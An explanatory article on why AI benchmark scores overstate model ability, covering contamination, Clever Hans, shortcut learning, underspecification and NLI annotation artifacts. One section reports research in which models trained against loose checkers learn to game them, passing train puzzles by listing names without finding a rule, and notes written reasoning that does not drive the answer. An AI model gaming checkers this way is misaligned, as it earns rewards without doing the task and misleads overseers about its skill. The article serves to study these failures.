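# Benchmark scores, shortcuts and trust: how AI test results overstate what a model can do

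## What does a benchmark score claim about a model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. For a language model, a program that learns to predict text, the tasks are usually questions. The developer runs the model on them and publishes the percentage it answers correctly. Most people see that percentage labeled as an ability, or capability, such as reading comprehension or reasoning. A capability should carry over to tasks that are not on the test, so even a correctly computed score may be poor evidence for it.

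*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers compared rival computers by their performance on standard jobs. In the 1980s the speech researcher Fred Jelinek, at IBM, promoted what he called the Common Task Framework, which combined public training data, a group of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scored every entry the same way. Researchers used it for speech recognition and machine translation, two narrow practical jobs, and those who had been getting results twice a year could now test an idea every hour.

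*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a benchmark of 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity".

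Two scoring rules are common for such questions. Exact match gives a point only when the system returns a reference answer word for word, while F1 gives partial credit. Suppose the reference answer is "within a cloud" and the system returns "cloud". The scorer drops the article, leaving two words in the reference. The returned word is correct, so precision (P) is 1, but it is only half of the reference, so recall (R) is 1/2. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), here 2/3, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. People do not get full marks. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance at 86.8% F1, based on how far their workers agreed with one another, while *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.2% F1 and 82.3% exact match. Whether a model has beaten humans on SQuAD therefore depends on which human figure is used.

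Rajpurkar and colleagues split the articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development (trying out versions of a system) and 10% for the final test. The test set must stay separate because a system that has already seen the questions and answers can memorize them and score full marks without reading anything. When test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. This was easy to prevent when benchmark makers also supplied the training data, but large language models learn from text gathered across the web, where test questions also circulate. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that the same problem can arise more slowly when a whole field keeps whichever methods do well on one popular test, so that the methods themselves come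 to fit that test.

### From a number to a decision

Someone who adopts a model because of its score has accepted four claims, usually without separating them:

1. The model answered these items correctly.
2. It would answer similar items about as well.
3. It has the skill after which the benchmark is named.
4. People can rely on it in use.

No claim on the list follows from the one above it. A system with a high score on SQuAD can illustrate what each claim would require.

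Even the count of correct answers needs checking, because a right answer in the wrong format can be marked wrong. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier evaluation project. The rankings agreed well on ten shared benchmarks, with a mean rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). On four others, where the model had to write out an answer that exactly matched a label, the mean correlation was 0.25, probably because HELM put worked examples before each question and Desai and colleagues did not. Only three models appear in both projects, so the correlations are rough, but the same model can evidently get quite different scores on the same questions.

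Whether the system would do as well on similar items depends on how similar they are. SQuAD's own test is a matched test, with questions from the same source as the training questions. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports results on new questions, collected with SQuAD's procedure from fresh Wikipedia articles and three other kinds of text. On *New York Times* articles, the models lost 3.8 F1 points on average and human readers lost 0.1. The articles were hardly any harder for people, so the models' loss reflects a weakness in the models. Human scores fell by about 3 points on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, so a fall in a model's score there would partly reflect harder text.

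A system could pass that check and still lack reading comprehension. Suppose someone adds a sentence to the precipitation paragraph: "Low pressure causes the temperature to fall." A reader who understands the question would ignore it, but a system that looks for words near "causes" and "fall" may now answer "low pressure". *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) tested systems by adding distracting sentences that shared words with the question but did not answer it. In one example, a system that had answered correctly switched to a wrong answer. The best system of the time scored 84.7% F1 on the ordinary test, not far below people. Rajpurkar and colleagues had found a sign of this problem in the original SQuAD experiments. Their own system did worse as the grammar of the question differed more from that of the sentence containing the answer, while people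 did not.

A high benchmark score also doesn't establish that a system is fit for a particular use. A hospital might want the system to pull drug doses out of discharge letters. SQuAD's questions nearly always have an answer in the paragraph (second readers marked only 2.6% as unanswerable), and a system built for it must always pick some stretch of text, but a discharge letter may contain no dose. An average score also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. For calibrated trust, which matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand, the hospital would need error rates on its own letters and some idea of who would catch the mistakes.

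### Clever Hans

The best-known example of a performer that seemed to have skills it lacked is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, and seemed to add, read, spell, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. A commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, looked for trickery and rightly found none, since von Osten was sincere.

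The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied two things, whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see him. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, reports these results:

| Test | Questioner knew the answer, or was in view | Questioner did not know it, or was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (knowledge varied) | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Adding two numbers (knowledge varied) | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |
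| Tapping a number in large blinders (view varied) | 89% of 56 right | 6% of 35 right |

Hans was watching people's heads. A questioner leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Hardly anyone noticed the movement, least of all the questioners. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked Hans for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14 instead of 7.

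The controls nearly failed because von Osten's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 tests. Von Osten counted them as blind trials, and anyone who did so would have concluded that the horse could answer without seeing anyone.

In machine learning terms, the head jerk was a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in one dataset but not in general. Stopping at the jerk was a shortcut, a rule or method that earns points on a test without the skill the test is meant to measure. Models can learn shortcuts without anyone designing them in, because training favours whatever rule produces right answers. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell mentions a system that classified photographs of skin tumours partly by whether they showed a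 ruler, since photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one.

More sums would not have exposed Hans, because he would have got those right too for any questioner who knew the answer and gave the usual signals. Pfungst had to take the cue away to find that Hans lacked the skill named in the third claim. As a test of arithmetic, the sums lacked what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity depends on the conditions of testing as well as on the questions, since the same sums became a fair test once the questioner did not know the answer.

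### Two warnings from 2021

Two 2021 papers co-written by the linguist Emily Bender raised this worry. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) discussed the success of BERT, a Google language model that had set records on SQuAD and on GLUE, a collection of English language tests. They argued that no language understanding was taking place. They cited experiments in which other researchers removed spurious cues from test data and showed how much the systems had relied on them. They also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model has no access to meaning, because a language pairs forms with meanings and the model trains only on form.

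The experiments concern particular systems on particular tests, and a later system might do better on them. The argument from form doesn't depend on scores. If it is sound, no result on a text-only test could count as evidence of understanding, so it is more a thesis about meaning than a criticism of benchmarks. But Bender and colleagues also made a more modest point that doesn't need either premise in full strength. If a model can pass a language test by handling form cleverly, beating the test may not bring anyone closer to a machine that understands, and the effort takes up research time. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading language conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and the time spent on that work might have gone to other approaches or to languages with less data.

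Raji and colleagues object to treating a few datasets as measures of general ability. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. No dataset can contain everything, and they conclude that a benchmark cannot measure a capability as broad as "language understanding".

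A limited sample can support reasonable conclusions, as when a driving test covers one route on one day. The stronger objection is to how the benchmarks' samples were chosen. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received about thirty, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or complicated formats. Nobody had first listed the skills that understanding requires, and some, such as handling negation, got too little attention. In ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues concede that a model that does well across GLUE's tasks has shown that it can transfer what it learned among them. They want to keep benchmarks but tie them to well-defined tasks, and to use other methods, such as error analysis, for broader questions.

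The public still sees inflated interpretations of benchmark scores. *Nature* covered Stanford University's 2024 AI Index under a headline claiming that AI now beats humans at basic tasks. Mitchell objected that the models had beaten humans only on benchmarks named after those tasks. She wrote that the names reflect what the makers of a dataset hope it tests.

### What benchmark papers define and report

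To learn how common these weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the experts answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring rule, and the paper's claims.

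Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the thing being measured, such as "harmlessness", has several rival definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), and an opinion piece by team members Bean, Hafner and colleagues, *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, both put the share without a clear definition at about half, but the paper's own count of missing definitions is 21.8%.

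Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters for the claim about similar items, because a test is a sample of the questions someone might have asked. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that gets 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so its long-run score on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%. So a three-point lead on a short test may be luck. The formula also assumes a fair sample, but 12.3% of the papers relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.

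Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. The review has limitations. Two experts who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and the review did not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review. More importantly, it records only what papers report, and a benchmark with no stated definition might still measure something useful. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

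Desai and colleagues used benchmark scores to examine validity. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate skills, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. When one benchmark of each kind was paired, a single ability score per model predicted its answers nearly as well as two separate scores did. A shared format, such as multiple choice, also predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. A model's rank on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to reasoning. The results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are one skill, because models that are better overall tend to be better at everything, and Desai and colleagues did not remove that general factor.

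Their most pointed example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong; the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or merely because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

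## Why do models learn shortcuts that tests reward?

Language models are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Because the algorithm checks only the answers, it will keep any rule that produces correct ones.

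### Rules that a matched test cannot tell apart

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn into four classes, each contained in the one before it. Its example is a network that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

1. All possible rules, most of them useless. Answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel is useless, because the moons contain white pixels too.
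2. Rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these fit only those particular pictures and fail on new ones from the same source, which researchers call overfitting.
3. Rules that also get a matched test right. These earn high benchmark scores, and shortcuts are among them.
4. The intended rule, which also gets a shifted test right. Researchers build a shifted test to differ from the training data, so that a shortcut stops working.

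Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could succeed by recognising the shapes, noting where they were, or counting white pixels. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when location no longer indicated shape, because it had learned the locations.

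No matched test, however long, could have revealed this. Location and shape agree in every picture from that source, so a network that uses location gives the same answers as one that uses shape and gets the same score. A longer test would only measure that score more precisely. To distinguish two rules, a test needs items on which they give different answers, which is why Pfungst had to find questioners who did not know the answers to the questions they asked Hans.

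A single shifted test also rules out only the shortcuts that its changes would break. If the new pictures had varied the sizes of the shapes and kept the old locations, a network that counted white pixels would have failed, but the one that used location would have passed. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favors shape over location, because both rules work equally well on them.

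### A cue and a learner that accepts it

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a cue in the data, and such cues can exist without anyone making a mistake. They often come from ordinary facts about the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can identify most photographs of cows by detecting grass, but it may then miss a cow on a beach. The same kind of network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Other cues come from how people collected the data. For example, one chest X-ray system recognised which hospital had taken the scan.

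Models learn shortcuts partly because most of these networks are trained to tell categories apart. A network can separate cats from elephants using any feature that differs between them, without learning what a whole cat looks like. Skin texture is enough for most photographs. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. Once a network can classify its training pictures by texture, it makes only small errors. Those errors drive the changes to its weights, so little remains to make it learn shape as well. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to blocking in animal learning, in which an animal that already expects food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a new signal that predicts food equally well.

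A different type of model may not learn the same shortcut from the same data. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network would not have learned the location rule for stars and moons, because it applies the same pattern detectors at every position in a picture.

A made-up test gives an idea of how many points a cue can be worth. Suppose every question has two possible answers. A certain word appears in 60% of the items, and in 90% of those it points to the right answer. A model that follows this cue where it can and guesses elsewhere scores

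0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, or 74%.

It beats a model that ignores the cue and gets 70% right through real skill. The test makers could rewrite the items so that the cue is right only half the time it appears (a balanced test) or only 10% of the time (a reversed test).

| Test | Cue right, where present | Model that uses the cue | Model with 70% skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 90% | 74% | 70% |
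| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Reversed | 10% | 26% | 70% |

The skilled model would gain from the cue too. If it can solve 40% of the items and guesses on the rest, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If it followed the cue on the rest instead, and the cue was as common and reliable there as elsewhere, it would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 84.4%. Training rewards this gain of 14 points just as it would reward a gain in skill, so a model can have some of the skill and still get much of its score from a cue.

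### Simplicity bias

Shape and location worked equally well on the star-and-moon pictures, but the network learned to use location. Simplicity bias, the tendency of the usual training algorithms to find simple rules and keep them, may partly explain why.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to classify it. Four standard image networks learned the task perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change the networks' results, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when only the photographs were useful for classification, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

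A network can learn a shortcut even when a better rule is within its reach and would score higher on a matched test. The experiment with digits and photographs could not show this, because the digits allowed a perfect score and the photographs apparently did not. Shah and colleagues ran a second experiment on artificial data, where they could measure a feature's simplicity exactly by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that separates the two answers. The simple feature needed only one piece but was right just 95% of the time. Each of the other features needed six pieces and was always right. Small networks relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95%. With that feature removed, the same kinds of network learned the others and scored 100%.

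Shah and colleagues also prove, on a simplified dataset, that networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) learn to rely on the simple feature. But they designed all of these datasets. They hypothesize that the spurious cues in real data are usually the simple features, and they present the wider reach of this hypothesis as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) similarly note that the early evidence came from partly artificial data, because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and show that the bias holds under it, again for networks with one hidden layer. Large language models have many more layers, so the claim that the same bias explains their shortcuts is an inference.

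Simplicity bias is also useful. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often regard it as a strength, since simple rules tend to work better on new data than complicated ones. The same bias that keeps a network from memorising its training examples may lead it to detect grass instead of cows, so removing the bias would not obviously make models better.

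### Equal scores, different rules

Luck can also affect which rule a network learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same general language model and differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On a test matched to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

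McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but a model that judges that it does whenever the two share all their words will get every such pair wrong. The copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. This spread reflected real differences between the copies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the copies that used grammar and the copies that matched words were in separate regions of the space of possible weights.

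A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a matched test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, extended the experiment with a larger version of BERT. They trained it from scratch five times and adapted each result to the task 20 times, which gave them 100 models that scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched test. They then ranked the models by that score and by accuracy on a shifted test that includes the swapped sentences. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Someone who picked the model with the highest benchmark score would have been hardly more likely to get one that handled grammar than someone who picked at random.

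In the made-up test, a model that ignores the cue scores lower, so training will favour the cue until the test makers change the data. Underspecification is different because a model can rely less on a shortcut and score just as well, as some of the BERT copies did with word matching. D'Amour and colleagues found the same with gender stereotypes. When they trained copies of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, the copies' agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a copy's association of jobs with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In such cases, a developer can get a less biased model with about the same score, but only by testing for the bias directly.

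### What a higher score could mean

Suppose that a new model scores 80% on the two-answer test from the earlier example. Let k be the share of items it solves by skill, and let h be the success rate of its heuristics, meaning shortcuts and guesses, on the remaining items. Then

score = k + (1 − k)h.

If the heuristics work as well as before, h is 0.74 and k is about 0.23 (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.74 ≈ 0.80), so the new model would truly solve nearly a quarter of the items. But k could also be 0 and h 0.80 if the model had found a second cue, as reliable as the first, so that 75% of the items now contained one of the two (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80). Or the model might use no cues and only guess on the items it can't solve, in which case h is 0.5 and k is 0.60.

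So a model that scores 80% could be using skill on none of the items, on 23% of them or on 60%. The score gives one equation with two unknowns, h and the share of items the model solves by skill. A balanced version of the test supplies a second equation. Every cue is right only half the time on that version, so h is 0.5, and the three models would score 50%, about 62% and 80%.

This calculation depends on the test makers knowing which cues to balance. If they miss one, h stays above 0.5 and they will overestimate the model's skill. The formula also treats skill as something a model either has or lacks on each item, and it assumes that rewriting the items does not make them harder. Even so, it shows why a rise from 74% to 80% could be real progress, better use of cues, or both.

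### Why more data is not enough

A larger training set from the same source does not solve the problem, because it contains the same cues at the same rate. In the made-up test, the cue appears in about 60% of the training items and is right in about 90% of those, whether there are a thousand items or a million. With more items, a model can learn the cue more exactly.

Models can keep relying on a shortcut even when a larger training set gives them more items on which the cue misleads, which should in principle favour a rule that is always right. Shah and colleagues gave their networks enough examples to learn the six-piece features perfectly, but the networks still relied on the simple feature that was wrong 5% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large and varied collections of real data keep systematic biases. For example, a larger collection of cow photographs will still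 mostly show cows on grass.

Data from different sources can help more, because a cue that works in one source may fail in another. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a standard image network, with BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of images. ResNet-50's average accuracy fell from 75.9% on ordinary photographs to 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, while BiT's fell from 86.2% to 55.5%. BiT's larger size and extra data together clearly helped, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. Chance still affected BiT's accuracy. Across copies that differed only in their random starting points, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

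### Cues from pretraining and from prompts

Large language models first learn from web text, a stage called pretraining. This makes it hard to say what a matched test would be, because the benchmark and the web text don't come from one well-defined source. A model can also learn a cue from the web text rather than from the benchmark's own training examples. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on these models, distinguishes "instinctive" shortcuts, which are preferences a model brings from its training, from "acquired" ones, which are patterns it picks up from examples in a prompt.

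Shift ciphers provide a clear case of the instinctive kind. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the procedure for decoding is the same whatever the number. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and below 3% on all the others. On a test made up of common shifts, it would have seemed able to decode shift ciphers in general. It probably did better on the common shifts because it had seen many more examples of them in pretraining, but this is an inference from the pattern of scores. To confirm it, someone would have to train models on texts with different mixtures of shifts and compare them.

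Cues in a prompt are easier to study, because the experimenter writes the prompt. People often give a language model a few worked examples before the real question. Suppose the task is to label sentences as positive or negative, and every example that mentions a city is negative. The model may then label a new sentence negative because it mentions a city. Researchers have planted such cues in prompts and seen accuracy fall, which is direct evidence that the cues affect the answers. The model's weights don't change in these experiments, so a shortcut can arise without further training.

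Larger models also seem to use shortcuts. Song and colleagues cite several studies in which increasing a model's size did not reduce its use of shortcuts, and others in which larger models used them more. One possible reason is that larger models are better at learning from examples in a prompt, including any accidental patterns in them. The survey covers models up to 2024, so its findings on size may not hold for later ones, which developers train differently.

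### Training that rewards only the final answer

Much of that difference lies in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that developers use this method because the right way to solve a problem is often hard to demonstrate, but the result is easy to check. A program called a checker can test whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether a piece of code passes its tests. So developers let the model find its own way to solve the problem and use the checker to reward it for the result.

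When a reward depends only on the final answer, a model earns the same for deriving the answer 12 as for finding it by trying small numbers. *VeriGate* (2026) describes such outcome rewards as reliable and hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy, but they carry no direct information about which steps were useful. The checker can also make mistakes. In mathematics it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls simple answer-matching brittle. A checker that accepts incorrect work creates shortcuts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker that runs only a few visible tests can reward code that does not do the intended job.

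*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) tests whether a weak checker makes a model learn shortcuts. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model must find a rule that explains the directions, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. A loose checker checks only whether the model's answer gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle. A model can pass without finding a rule, by listing only the eastbound trains by name, such as train 0. A stricter checker first gives all the trains and cars new names, so a list of the old names fails while a rule about red cars still works.

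Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-weight model for about 500 steps each, one with a loose checker and one with a strict checker. In the run with the loose checker, scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the loose score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the run with the strict checker. Only the checker differed between the runs, so the loose reward must have produced the shortcut. This was one pair of runs with a fairly small model and a single kind of puzzle, so it shows that a loose checker can produce shortcuts, but not how often that happens.

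Results on the same puzzles were more mixed for models already in use. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model in the comparison, solved only 3% of the 250 hardest puzzles under the strict checker. On another 184 of them, it gave an answer that only the loose checker would accept, which would have raised its score to about 77%. The full GPT-5 took this shortcut on just 4 of 1,000 puzzles. OLMo-3, an open model known to have gone through this type of reinforcement learning, never took it in either of the two sizes tested, though a version with longer training did so 13 times. Models without such training never took it. Helff and colleagues conclude that the training is responsible, but OpenAI's methods are not public, so they had to presume how GPT-5 was trained. They showed the link by experiment in the 7-billion-weight model, but for the models already in use it is only plausible.

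GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it could use more computation on each puzzle, going from none at the lowest setting to more than 80 at the highest. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding ways around the checker. But the model's strict score on the hardest puzzles also rose, from 8% to 44%. This is consistent with the formula for k and h, which allows skill and shortcuts to increase together.

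Even a perfect checker of final answers would not check the model's written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether that reasoning affects the answer. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability hardly changed, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Accuracy improved, but on 19 of the tasks the reasoning affected the answer less after training.

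On tasks where the written reasoning hardly mattered and did not make the answer clear to a second model, Yu and colleagues found that models trained to answer directly did about as well. The experiment shows that a correct answer preceded by plausible reasoning is weak evidence that the model reached the answer that way. It does not prove that the models had learned shortcuts, meaning rules that fail on a shifted test, because a network might carry out a sound method internally while writing irrelevant steps.

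Developers could reward the steps as well as the answer, usually by having another trained model score each step. But as *VeriGate* notes, the scoring model can be biased, and the model being trained may learn to exploit its errors. Yu and colleagues tried a simpler method on eight tasks where the model's answers had depended little on its reasoning. They first trained the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, without the final answers, and then rewarded correct answers as before. With no worked solutions, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With the larger sets of worked solutions (up to 512), it reached between 50% and 63%, and the answers depended much more on the steps.

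## How did early language tests overstate understanding?

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers developed several methods for detecting shortcuts in language tests. They did much of this work on natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so the right answer is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the right answer is neutral.

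The task looked like a good test of understanding because a reader seems to need both sentences and has to combine grammar, word meanings and everyday knowledge. The first large English dataset for it, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Paid online workers read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same procedure with premises from a wider range of texts.

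### Answering from half of the question

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) removed the premises and trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of neighbouring words appeared. Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption they haven't seen. Yet the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

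A model that sees only part of each question is called a partial-input baseline. This one succeeded because the workers' habits left patterns in the data, called annotation artifacts. Workers who needed a false sentence often added "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. For a true sentence, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For a sentence that might be true, they added a plausible detail, such as "tall", "favorite" or a reason introduced by "because". These details made neutral hypotheses longer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

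The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The two-dogs example comes from SNLI's own guidelines, and its hypotheses already contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"). The pairs that workers wrote this way may all be correct, so someone checking them one at a time could approve every one and miss the pattern, which appears only across many pairs.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into an easy set, which the classifier had answered correctly without the premise, and a hard set, which it had answered incorrectly. They tested three leading models on both sets, this time with the full question. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI tests, its score fell from 77.0% overall to 64.1% on the hard items.

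Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and owe most of their success to the easy items. But 67% of the SNLI items were easy, so a model that did equally well on both sets would get 67% of its correct answers from the easy items. DIIN got about 72% of its correct answers from them (0.67 × 93.4 / 86.5). A model can also solve an easy item by comparing the two sentences properly. And since the classifier got every hard item wrong by definition, DIIN's 72.7% accuracy on the hard items must come from something beyond the cues the classifier used. The gap between the two sets suggests that the full score was inflated but doesn't measure the inflation exactly.

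Deleting the easy items wouldn't fix the dataset. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the remaining uses of the word would all be in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it would become a cue for those labels. Deleting easy items would also remove useful examples, such as those from which a model can learn that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance the cues across the labels.

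### Does a model use the cue?

A partial-input baseline is a separate model trained on only part of the input that the full model gets. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares it to a person who has to learn the task with half of each question missing. That person would have to rely on artifacts in the remaining half, but might do the task properly if given the whole question.

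To test this, they picked SNLI items that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote only the premise so that the right answer changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction", which is now wrong.

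They tested RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, after training it on the ordinary SNLI data. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible label changes, but 42% on changes from neutral to entailment, although the paper's text describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. The average was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. Some of that drop may come from ambiguous items. When one author labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers, the two authors' agreement was 0.78 on a scale corrected for chance, or roughly 85% of the answers. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored only 16%.

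RoBERTa therefore used the premise much of the time, even though its training data was full of artifacts. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a high partial-input score as a warning that models might be ignoring part of the question. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covered more tasks and datasets, was less reassuring. It found that some full models do rely on cues in part of the input, depending on the task and the data. The difference between a cue being available and a model relying on it still matters in current work. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies AI judges that look for the error in a record of another system's actions. It moves one cue in the record and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from moving the cue.

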